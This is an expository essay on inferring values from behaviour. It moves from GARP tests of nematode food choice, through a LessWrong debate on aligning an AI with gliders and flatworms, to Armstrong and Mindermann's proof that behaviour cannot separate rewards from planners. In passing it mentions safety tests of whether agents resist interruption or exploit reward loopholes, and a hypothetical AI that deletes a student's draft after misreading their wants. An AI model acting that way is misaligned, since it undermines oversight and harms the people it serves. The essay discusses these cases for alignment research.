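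The function fits the averages closely, but so would others. Squaring U leaves every bundle in the same order and predicts the same choices, so we can't infer from the choices how much better one bundle is than another. Other functions could also fit the data from the seven choice sets but rank untested bundles differently.

### Random choice usually passes too

Passing the test is strong evidence of preferences only if a subject without preferences would probably fail it. Katzen and colleagues simulated a chooser that picked its share of *Comamonas* at random in each of the seven choice sets, and it passed 87% of the time. Two such choosers, one for each group of worms, would both pass about 76% of the time. The absence of violations therefore favours utility maximisation over random choice by a factor of only 1/0.76, or about 1.3.

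The test is easy to pass because two choices can conflict only if their budget lines cross, so that each set offers something the other doesn't. Nine of the 21 pairs of choice sets differ in the density of only one food. In those pairs, one set offers at least as much as the other at every mixture, so a conflict is practically impossible.

A standard collection of 11 budgets is a much stricter test, which random choices pass only 6% of the time. Katzen and colleagues report that worms would almost certainly pass, but they predicted the choices from a curve fitted to the original seven budgets instead of offering worms the 11. In that curve, the share of *Comamonas* always rises with its relative density, and they prove that any such curve satisfies GARP. If two budget lines cross, a violation would require the worm to eat less *Comamonas* in the set where its relative density is higher. But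 the worm uses a larger share of its pumps on *Comamonas* there, and each of those pumps brings in more of it. The prediction for the 11 budgets could hardly have failed, so it adds little evidence.

The proof also covers a worm that ignores its food. If it swings its head evenly, it makes half its pumps on each side whatever the densities are, and its choices perfectly fit the utility function U = q_C × q_B. Averaging makes the problem worse, because a group of worms that each chose at random would also average about half. The worms' choices changed with density and with training, which is good evidence that they respond to food, and satisfying GARP adds very little to that evidence.

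Worms can be inconsistent in other settings. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) examined choices between pairs of attractive odours. According to Katzen and colleagues, those choices were mostly transitive, with a considerable number of exceptions. But they involve no amounts or prices, so they can't replace a stricter GARP test.

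### Preferences or the mechanics of a swinging head

In the published peer review of the study by Katzen and colleagues, one reviewer proposed a simpler explanation. *Comamonas* might give off more of a single attractive odour, and the worm might lean towards whichever stream smells stronger. A worm that did this could also pass GARP. Katzen and colleagues replied in the final paper that worms can tell the two foods apart. Worms pumped equally fast in whichever food they were raised on, and more slowly in the other. This is good evidence that worms distinguish the foods, but it does not show that they use this ability when they swing their heads in the Y-chip.

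The reviewer also objected that the worms never choose between bundles, because they sample both streams continuously and don't know when the experiment will end. Katzen and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't require a chooser to know its budget, and that the chip imposes the trade-off physically. This is a fair defence of the test, but the objection makes it harder to interpret the fitted utility as a preference. The worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both foods, so their "purchases" depended almost entirely on how long their heads stayed on each side.

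The worms' habit of mixing the foods may therefore have little to do with taste. Katzen and colleagues suggest that worms might benefit from variety, or might keep checking the other stream in case something better appears. They also suggest that a worm may be unable to reverse a head swing quickly enough. If so, a value of ρ below 1 partly reflects this physical limit. In one choice set the trained worms fed almost entirely on *Comamonas*, so the limit isn't absolute, but it could still affect feeding in the other sets.

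### How the assumptions differ from those of IRL

To apply GARP, a researcher must know what the subject could have chosen and assume that more is better and that preferences stay the same. IRL usually also requires transition probabilities, a discount factor and a planner, which is the assumed map from a reward function to a policy. GARP can also show that no increasing utility function fits the choices, as with the shopper, whereas an IRL algorithm will usually return a reward function even if the animal has none.

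But GARP avoids a model of planning only when it is used to test whether choices are consistent. Interpreting the fitted utility as what a worm wants also requires assuming that the worm could have taken any mixture on its budget line and took the one it preferred most. That assumption is a model of planning, because it describes how the worm turns preferences into behaviour.

The results also cover only choices the experimenter arranged. Unlike the reward inferred from thermotaxis, which implies a prediction for a new plate, though a doubtful one, the seven choice sets imply nothing about a third kind of bacteria or about whether a worm would cross a cold strip to reach *Comamonas*.

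In a later study from the same laboratory, *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (2025), Millet, Faumont and colleagues did predict new choices. They used an antibiotic to grow elongated bacteria, which have the same nutrients as normal bacteria but take worms more pumps of the throat to eat. In a T-shaped maze with both kinds at equal densities, about 55% of the worms on food were on the normal kind. The worms were indifferent when the elongated bacteria were 1.5 times as dense. Millet and colleagues concluded that worms value elongated bacteria as much as normal bacteria at two-thirds the density, and correctly predicted indifference at two other pairs of densities in the same ratio.

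This is better evidence for a stable trade-off than the GARP result, because the prediction could have failed. But Millet and colleagues report no other ratios at the new densities, and the worms might have been indifferent at other ratios too. A reviewer of their study also noted that they measured indifference in groups. A group can split evenly even if every worm has a preference.

The worms may have produced the pattern in the maze without comparing the two foods, by leaving sooner when the food was hard to eat. When Millet and colleagues filmed single worms with one patch of food, the worms entered elongated and normal bacteria equally readily but left the elongated bacteria more readily.

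### Looking for utility in the neurons

If a neuron's activity followed the fitted utility, it might provide evidence for that utility that is independent of the worms' choices. Katzen and colleagues first studied worms with a mutation that impairs two pairs of sensory neurons, AWC and ASE. These worms still preferred *Comamonas*, but training had no detectable effect on them, so at least one of the two pairs probably contributes to the learned part of the preference. Training also had no detectable effect on worms with little dopamine.

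The researchers then recorded from AWC, using a protein that glows when the neuron is active. AWC became more active when food disappeared and when *Comamonas* gave way to *Bacillus*. To compare this activity with utility, they alternated the two foods every two seconds at each of the seven pairs of densities. The correlation between AWC's activity and the fitted utility was close to zero in both trained and untrained worms. They also found no significant correlation with the value of the chosen food or with more than a dozen related quantities. AWC responded most strongly when the two foods were about equally dense, and the researchers suggest that it signals changes in food quality.

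With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The correlation for the trained worms' preference was about 0.57, calculated from the published statistics, and a reviewer thought the plot suggested a real relationship. The study therefore found no evidence that AWC tracks utility, but it can't rule out a moderate link with preference.

The recordings are independent of the choices because they came from worms held in a different chip, where they didn't feed, but the researchers had fitted the utility to the choices. The fitted utility also depends on the densities of the foods, so a neuron's activity might correlate with it even if the neuron responded only to density.

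The effect of training is more informative because the densities stayed the same. After training, AWC responded more strongly to the removal of *Comamonas* but not detectably more to the removal of *Bacillus*. This agrees with the trained worms' stronger preference for *Comamonas* and is the closest the study comes to an independent check. But training may have made the worms better at recognising *Comamonas* without making them like it more.

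*Economic Decision Making and Neural Correlates of Subjective Value in the Nematode Worm, Caenorhabditis elegans*, from the University of Oregon, reports that AWC is necessary for normal choices but doesn't fully explain them. It suggests that a network of neurons jointly represents value. A test of this would again be independent only if researchers measured each neuron's contribution without fitting it to the worms' choices.

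Growth offers another kind of independent evidence. *Caenorhabditis elegans Genomic Response to Soil Bacteria Predicts Environment-Specific Genetic Effects on Life History Traits* (2009) reports that worms ranked four bacteria in the same order as their own fitness on each. In a 2021 preprint of their study, Katzen and colleagues called fitness an objective measure of welfare and expected the two to diverge little in such a simple animal. Their worms did prefer the food on which they grow faster. But the growth rates on the two foods, 0.50 and 0.43 per day, are so close that a worm maximising growth would have fed only on the denser food in nearly every choice set. The worms instead fed on both. Either they want something besides growth or they can't keep their heads still enough to feed on only one food, and the growth rates can't show which.

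## Gliders and flatworms as test cases for value learning

Nobody can ask a nematode why it feeds from both streams. In 2022, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, suggested that this makes simple organisms a good test for value learning. The commenter argued that if designers can't align an AI system with a flatworm, they have little reason to think they can align one with people.

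The suggestion appeared in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a thread for questions about a series of debates on AI strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had just published the last of these debates. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) calls the debates relatively raw and unedited. The replies to the commenter are only a few sentences each and contain no experiments, but they raise the question of what success would mean when the subject can't confirm it.

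### The challenge

The commenter's first example was a planarian, a flatworm with fairly simple behaviour and a well-known nervous system. An AI would have to interpret whatever the flatworm did as a request for food, shelter, entertainment or "uplift", which presumably means making it more capable. An AI that did nothing would fail, since it would be useless to the flatworm. The commenter asked what test could show that the AI was acting on the flatworm's values.

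The second example, a glider in Conway's Game of Life, was simpler still. The game is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The question was whether an optimiser could find a starting board on which the gliders' inferred values are satisfied at every later step. The commenter accepted that the right attitude to gliders might be indifference, but wanted to see the reasoning, because an AI would apply the same reasoning to other organisms.

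We can't ask gliders or flatworms what they value, and the commenter thought that people might be at least as hard for an advanced AI to understand. The commenter's best case was that different methods of inferring values would give different answers for simple organisms but almost identical answers for complex ones. Otherwise, someone would have to tell the good methods from the bad before an AI chose one. There is little reason to expect the answers to be closer for complex organisms, because they have more beliefs and make more kinds of mistakes, so the methods can differ in more ways.

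### Why a glider's path reveals nothing

Rohin Shah, one of the debaters, answered in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* with a scheme for aligning an AI with a glider. The scheme trains the AI by reinforcement learning in the Game of Life, giving it +1 each time the glider moves forward and −1 each time something disrupts the glider. He assumed that the commenter would dislike this because it picks the glider's values arbitrarily. For Shah, the relevant difference was that humans can provide rewards to the systems they train, while gliders can't provide the rewards that would define their values.

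IRL can't make the choice any less arbitrary. Suppose an observer tries to infer the glider's reward from its path, and treats the whole board as the state. The rules allow only one next board, so the glider has one possible action in every state. The Boltzmann rule divides a term for the chosen action by the sum of the terms for all possible actions. With only one action the two are equal, so the glider's move has probability 1 at every step, whatever the reward, and so does its whole path. Bayes' rule then gives

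P(R|path) ∝ P(path|R) × P(R) = 1 × P(R),

so the observer's beliefs don't change. An observer who starts out thinking that gliders are twice as likely to enjoy moving as to hate it will think the same after a million steps.

The other methods fail in the same way. Ng and Russell's inequalities compare the chosen action with the alternatives, so they don't restrict the reward when there are no alternatives. In the maximum-entropy method, the expected feature counts equal the observed ones for any weights, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay where they started.

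The method that Yamaguchi and colleagues used on nematodes would give a more misleading result. Every value function makes the glider's path equally probable, so the estimate depends only on the smoothness penalty, which favors a constant function. The corresponding reward is zero everywhere. That result comes entirely from the penalty, but it could be mistaken for a discovery that the glider wants nothing.

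More varied experiments would not help either, because a glider has only one possible action on any board. Amin and Singh could locate a simulated agent's reward by redesigning its environment because the agent had a choice to make in each new one.

The choice of reward would still greatly affect what an AI did. An AI using Shah's reward would clear obstacles from the glider's path, while one using the same reward with the signs reversed would put obstacles there. Both rewards fit the glider's past movements perfectly, and the glider can't object to either outcome.

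### What changes when the subject has alternatives

A flatworm can turn left, turn right or stop. When one reaches a fork between a lit arm and a shaded arm, an observer might consider it equally likely that the flatworm values the shaded arm 2.20 more than the lit one or the lit arm 2.20 more than the shaded one. With a rationality parameter of 1, the flatworm would choose shade 90% of the time under the first hypothesis and 10% of the time under the second. A single turn into the shade therefore raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%. If the flatworm chooses shade in nine trials out of ten, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis become 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. Observing a glider would leave the odds at 1 to 1, no matter how long the observer watched.

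However, the observer decided that "left" and "right" were actions, and the calculation doesn't test whether this was reasonable. If the observer describes a weighted coin as choosing between heads and tails, and it lands on heads 90% of the time, the same calculation gives the coin a preference of 2.20 for heads.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and miss a reward that could be recovered. The Game of Life can run any computer program on a large enough board, so somebody could build the noisy two-state program from earlier out of live and dead cells, with a pseudorandom number generator to produce its mistakes. Described cell by cell, this pattern has one possible action at each step, like the glider, and an observer would learn nothing about its reward. Described as a program that moves between A and B, it has two actions, and the observer can recover the gap of 2.44. A flatworm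 described molecule by molecule might not have alternatives either. Whether a subject has only one possible action therefore depends on how it is described, and IRL doesn't specify which description to use.

One reason to treat the flatworm's turns as choices, but not the coin's landings, is that the flatworm responds to what it senses. If the experimenter moves the shade to the other arm and the flatworm follows it, something about shade is guiding the flatworm. The coin lands on heads 90% of the time wherever the shade is. But a thermostat also responds to what it senses, and so does a simulated nematode that merely curves more when it is cooling. Responsiveness makes it reasonable to speak of alternatives, but it doesn't show that the subject has values.

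### A universe of well-fed worms

Charlie Steiner, another participant in the thread, was more sympathetic to testing on simple organisms. He thought researchers should be able to run an alignment scheme on *C. elegans* and get a universe full of well-fed worms, which would be a decent sign that they hadn't made a serious error. He granted that this would leave out several problems that arise with people, who are more complicated and have preferences about their own preferences. He also thought we would have to accept that the worms' values, as the scheme represented them, would depend on interpretation.

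This seems right, but failure would be much more informative than success. If a scheme starved the worms, no one should trust it with people. If it fed them, that might only be because its designers already believed that worms want food and adjusted the scheme until it fed them. The mouse and nematode experiments had a similar weakness, because researchers could have found the water port or the 20°C peak without IRL. A stricter trial would use animals whose upbringing and past diet the designers don't know, and compare the scheme's choices with records kept by other researchers.

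Those records could confirm what the worms seek, but nothing the worms did in the experiments on thermotaxis and food choice indicates that a worm prefers a world with more worms, let alone a universe full of them. That part of Steiner's outcome must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the idea that evolution favours organisms that multiply, or from a human view of what is good for a species. A single worm kept comfortable and fed for as long as possible would fit the experiments equally well. The two outcomes would require an AI to use the universe's resources very differently, and we can't determine from the worms' behaviour which is right.

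### Whether a flatworm has values at all

The original commenter later listed three things that designers might prove about a simple system on their first attempt. The first is that the system has no coherent values, so an AI can be indifferent to what happens to it. The second is that an AI would preserve the status quo and neither harm nor help the system. The third is that an AI would act on the full extrapolation of the system's values, meaning roughly what the system would want if all its values were worked out consistently. The commenter thought designers had a reasonable chance of proving one of the first two for a toy system. The attempt might also reveal a target between the second and third that would be easier to reach in the human case.

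In the second proposal, the commenter suggested that the values of flatworms or bacteria might already be so well aligned with reproductive success that an AI wouldn't have to intervene. This has a serious flaw, because an animal with perfectly consistent wants can still be hungry. An AI that left the flatworm alone failed the original challenge, and it is not clear why a proof that the flatworm's values are consistent should change that.

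Reproductive success may also be a poor guide to values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that natural selection had optimised his ancestors strictly for passing on their genes, and that he doesn't care about this at all. Flatworms can't form an opinion about their genes, so they may differ from people in this respect. But if selection can produce creatures whose values have little to do with what it selected for, researchers would have to check whether reproductive success is a good guide to values in each species.

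Another commenter objected to the first proposal, arguing that even if gliders lack values, we shouldn't expect to be able to prove it. Such a proof might contradict a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that any agent whose preferences between gambles are sufficiently consistent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because a glider never chooses between gambles. But the objector was right that watching a glider can't establish that it has no values, because its path fits every reward function equally well. The objector also considered a proof based on the glider's causal structure, and pointed out that having no values isn't obviously the same as having no experiences. The original commenter had expected a proof that gliders have no values to include a theory of experience.

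The same objector argued that planarian flatworms have no values for us to understand, and that they tell us nothing because they can't talk, not because their minds are alien to ours. In the objector's view, people understand animals that evolved for some social life well enough. The objector had taught a cat to signal hunger by jumping onto a particular surface, and thought cats plainly value food and the absence of irritating noises. The objector concluded that an AI far more capable than we are, with a good knowledge of evolution, should have little trouble inferring what people want.

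If flatworms have no values, then failing to find them doesn't suggest that an AI would fail with humans, and the original challenge is much weaker. But the objector gave no test for having values, so we can't tell where they begin between a flatworm and a cat. The cat's signal is helpful because the owner can check whether the cat eats after jumping and refuses food when it hasn't jumped. However, the owner trained this behaviour with food. A highly capable AI might learn to predict people's desires very well, but good predictions don't guarantee that it has learned the right reward, as in the example of the commuter who never took a taxi.

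Standard IRL can't detect the absence of values, as the glider and the coin show, so a method that could would be useful. Researchers could use gliders and weighted coins as controls, just as mice without water at the port served as a control for the thirsty ones. Any method that confidently found values in these controls would be a poor guide to flatworms.

### Simulated organisms as test beds

A simulated animal would allow many more experiments than a living one. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) proposes building realistic simulations of nematodes, fruit flies and zebrafish, and using them for research on AI and its safety. The nematode has 302 neurons, the fruit fly roughly 100,000 and the zebrafish roughly 10 million. This is a position paper and reports no experiments.

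Sarma and colleagues point to projects already under way in biological research. OpenWorm, an international open-science project, was working towards a realistic simulation of *C. elegans* in which activity in the model nervous system drives the muscles of a simulated body. Neurokernel had similar aims for the fruit fly. Sarma and colleagues argue that such simulations need a body and an environment as well as a brain, partly because changes in behaviour are easier to interpret than recordings of thousands of neurons.

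Sarma and colleagues' main safety proposal is to adapt tests that researchers already run on artificial agents in small simulated worlds. These tests check, for example, whether an agent lets people interrupt it, avoids harmful side effects, copes with unfamiliar conditions and refrains from exploiting loopholes in its reward. They compare exploiting such loopholes to addiction, and ask how susceptibility to it varies across the animal kingdom and whether adding modules to a simulated nervous system could reduce it. They acknowledge that moving from today's highly simplified tests to realistic nervous systems will be very hard.

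In these tests the organism stands in for the AI, and researchers check whether it behaves safely. The LessWrong commenter wanted the organism to stand in for the human, with a separate AI trying to serve it. Even if a simulated flatworm passed every test of the first kind, researchers would not know whether an AI could learn its values. The same software could support both kinds of test, but the second also needs some standard for what the simulated animal wants.

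Sarma and colleagues instead approach human values through research on emotion. They suggest dividing our values into reward systems that all mammals share (such as play, fear and care), specifically human elaborations of these systems, and the products of thousands of years of deliberation and culture. An AI could start with this division and refine it by observing and interacting with people. In Bayesian IRL terms, they want to give the AI a better prior, so that it needs fewer examples and has fewer chances to do harm while it learns. The quality of that prior depends on the quality of the research behind it, and Sarma and colleagues regard doubts about the reproducibility of findings in biology and psychology as a key obstacle. They set up a project to collect candidate studies for replication.

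### Would access to every neuron settle it?

With a complete and accurate simulation of a nematode, researchers could restart it from the same state as often as they liked, change the temperature or the food, and remove any neuron. They could put a cold strip between the worm and its favourite temperature, or offer it thousands of pairs of foods without its appetite changing between trials. These experiments would rule out many of the reward functions that fit the existing recordings. They would also raise another of the LessWrong commenter's worries, that a procedure might discover an organism's values by subjecting it to every possible input, including torture. The commenter objected to torturing simulated organisms as well as real ones.

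Even so, the researchers would not find a reward written in the code, whereas the programmer of the two-state agent could. The builders of a simulated nematode would copy its neurons, connections and muscles, none of which is labelled as a goal. Ikeda and colleagues could inspect every connection in their model worm's simplified circuit. They found a steering rule, but the rule did not show whether the worm values anything.

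A complete simulation would also make an inferred reward unnecessary for prediction. Researchers could find out what the worm would do on a steeper gradient by running the simulation on one. They would need a reward function only to decide which outcomes were good for the worm, and correct predictions don't show which outcomes those are.

Knowing the cause of a behaviour can still leave the preference unclear. Takeishi and colleagues found that the AWC neurons keep starved nematodes from returning to the temperature they grew up at. Even if complete recordings showed exactly how, researchers would still have to decide whether to count AWC's influence as part of what the worm wants or as an obstacle to it.

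The best case for looking at neurons relies on comparing animals with people. Sarma and colleagues note that insects share many of the chemical systems behind motivation with vertebrates, and that vertebrates from zebrafish upwards have basal ganglia, structures involved in controlling movement. If activity in one of these systems reliably accompanied wanting something in humans, similar activity in a fly would be some evidence that the fly wanted something too. The evidence would be weaker for animals less like us, and it would depend on people being able to report what they want.

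People don't always know that either. Vaniver, another participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, imagined having an AI whose thinking was completely transparent while remaining "a black box to myself". Vaniver would still be unable to tell whether the AI was aligned, because it wasn't clear whether the AI should serve Vaniver's present self or the same person across time, or which side to take in Vaniver's inner conflicts. Shah replied that resolving such philosophical difficulties is up to the user, and that he doesn't count it as part of alignment. A person can at least attempt this, but whoever interprets a flatworm's neurons would have to do it on the flatworm's behalf.

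## People who make mistakes

Unlike a glider, a person has alternatives, so their behaviour is some evidence of what they want. But every method so far has assumed a planner that links rewards to behaviour, and people make systematic mistakes that the usual planners leave out.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who thinks the student plans well must conclude that the student wanted to miss it. One who thinks the student overvalues the short term might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI system with that belief might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Most people would say that the student underestimated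 the work. An observer needs to know both what the student did and how the student turns wants into plans to reach that answer.

### One policy, several planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, which takes R and produces the policy π = p(R). Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every state cannot tell from π which pair is correct, because every pair with p(R) = π fits equally well.

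The noisy two-state program shows how different these pairs can be. It heads for B 90% of the time, and its programmer knows this is because it values being in B 2.44 more than being in A. An observer who doesn't know the planner could explain the same behavior in other ways.

| Planner | Reward in A | Reward in B | How often it heads for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 0 | 2.44 | 90% |
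| Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans like the first | 0 | −2.44 | 90% |
| Ignores the reward and heads for B nine times in ten | Anything | Anything | 90% |

The program in the second row hates B and reliably goes there anyway.

The experiments that distinguished rival rewards when the planner was known don't help here. If the programmer lowers the discount factor to 0.5, the first and second programs both head for B 77% of the time. If a fault swaps the two actions, both adapt in the same way. The two minus signs cancel in every world, so no experiment on behaviour can separate these programs. The third can also match their behaviour if its planner is a list of what to do in each world. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider this ambiguity worse than the one for agents of known rationality, which observation in enough environments can resolve.

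For any policy π, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Pairing that planner with any reward function R therefore produces π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

An assistant that took over from the program and believed the second row would keep it in A for ever. By the programmer's reward it would collect nothing, when moving to B was worth 22. Nor can the assistant protect itself by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. For any policy π,

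max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R),

so whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as regret can ever be.

Suppose the reward in each state can be anything from −1 to 1, and the assistant starts in A. If A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, an assistant that moves to B for good collects −8 instead of 10, a regret of 18. If the values are reversed, staying in A leads to the same regret. Tossing a coin once to choose between staying and moving reduces the expected regret to 9 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less.

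Bayesian IRL doesn't avoid the problem either. It needs the probability of the behaviour given a reward, which is

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R, p) P(p),

and this requires a prior probability P(p) for each planner. Take an observer who has no opinion about which state the program prefers, but is 99% sure that the program is Boltzmann-rational and gives the other 1% to the planner that reverses signs. After a million steps, the observer will be 99% sure that the program prefers B. That figure is just their initial confidence in the planner, and another million steps won't change it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

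### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simpler explanations, as scientists routinely do, doesn't rule out a planner that reverses every reward, even though such a planner sounds contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. In the usual prior based on this measure, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability.

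They consider three degenerate pairs, none of which gives a sensible account of mistakes:

- The planner ignores the reward and outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. The person always does exactly what they want.
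- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Every action is the worst one available.

A short piece of code can take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour and apply its planner to its reward, which gives π. Another short piece can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most the few bits needed for those two pieces of code. Similarly, if a sensible pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), which takes only two extra minus signs to describe.

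The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result is false for some languages. For example, a language could give the correct pair the code "0" and every other pair an enormously long code. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so this is a gap in the formal argument. The gap is of little practical help, though, because the designer of such a language would already have to know the correct pair.

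Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count heavily against it. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair also depends on judgements that vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about which answer to a well-known problem about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

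If the sensible pair were 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and observing behaviour could not change that ratio because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The conjecture seems plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible pair were among the simplest, the degenerate pairs would be too.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs still do well if the measure also counts computing time, though for two of the three they have to give the planner access to the reward's source code. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the pair in which the person wants nothing, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the other two. Some people suggested to them that the planner and the reward should be about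 equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, but someone could get around it by using one degenerate pair in half the states and another in the rest.

The theorem leaves some room for studying a person's internal workings. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may well have one part that represents what they want and another that plans. The first degenerate pair would keep that program intact but label all of it "planner". A search for simple explanations might therefore find the right program, leaving the problem of identifying which part represents the person's wants.

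Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who has a full house. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to have that hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this round, and the call fits both. If we could read Alice's algorithm and saw that it estimated the odds from the cards and called when she was likely to win, we would conclude that she wanted money. But that conclusion holds only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents the probability of winning. With a brain, researchers would have to supply the labels themselves, as they would for a simulated nematode.

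### How people read one another

But people infer one another's goals all the time. Most people who hear about the graduate student would agree that the student wanted to finish on time.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but answer that the theorem also applies to people. If people reach the same conclusions about each other, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. In the student's case, one might be that people generally dislike losing sleep, and another that someone who makes a plan usually wants it to succeed.

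This answer is logically right, and "not learned from observation" is less strange than it sounds. A child learns about regret by hearing people say they wish they had started earlier. But treating such a remark as a sincere report of what the speaker wanted is already a normative assumption, because the remark is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward could produce it from the opposite preferences.

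It is less clear how much has to be assumed. One modest assumption, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to exclude the person who hates everything they seek and the person whose wants have no effect. But it is consistent with the degenerate pair in which people always do exactly what they want. To exclude that pair, somebody has to say which actions are mistakes. This is much harder, and people agree about it less. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on people's agreement to explain how we understand each other, and on people's disagreement to argue that the sensible pair is complex. Both can be true if people agree about ordinary cases and disagree about others, but an AI system would need the right answer in those other cases too.

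Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because people who judge their neighbours using the same assumptions will make the same errors.

### Writing the mistakes into the model

One way to supply normative assumptions is to build the expected mistakes into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. Their agent walks around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. It may wrongly believe a closed restaurant is open. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a meal d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strong the discounting is.

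Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preference as it gets closer to a reward. Suppose the discount rate k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a vegetarian meal is worth 20. The agent starts three steps from the donut store and five from the vegetarian café, and its route to the café passes the donut store. At the start, the donut's discounted value is 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal's is 20/6 = 3.3, so the agent sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut's value is 10 and the meal, still two steps away, has a discounted value of 20/3 = 6.7, so the agent goes in. Evans and colleagues call an agent that doesn't foresee this reversal "naive". A "sophisticated" agent predicts it and may take a longer route that avoids the donut store.

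The algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount strength, noise and type of agent. Starting from uniform priors, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination according to how likely that combination makes the observed walk. In one example, an agent eats at the donut store twice and at the vegetarian café once, after a detour. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because avoiding temptation would explain the detour.

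No true reward existed for these walks, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of human volunteers. First, 120 people rated explanations for walks by an agent that had previously favoured the café, and they scored explanations highest when the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the agent had done before or whether it knew which restaurants were open. The model and the volunteers agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of the judgements favoured the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so an even split is quite possible.

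The comparison suggests that the model captures some of the assumptions people make about each other in a familiar setting. It can't show that those assumptions are right, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work. Their model also makes a normative assumption, because it treats the undiscounted values, 20 and 10, as what the agent really prefers and the visit to the donut store as a lapse. Someone else could say that the agent likes donuts best when it is next to them, and that it made no mistake.

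### Learning the mistakes from data

A model with built-in biases works only if its designers included the right ones. Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could instead learn from data how a person plans.

The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. A myopic one planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping sideways, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six were Boltzmann-noisy versions of these. The researchers generated the true rewards at random, so they could score an inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by following it, as a percentage of the maximum.

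The planner is a network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. When the rewards are known, training adjusts the planner until its policies match the demonstrator's. Once the planner is trained, the same procedure can hold it fixed and adjust the reward instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning both without extra assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, the algorithm received the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and inferred the other 1,000 rewards. In the other, it received no rewards, started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

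The table gives the main results. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | True reward, average over all demonstrators | True reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume an optimal person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
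| Network trained to assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
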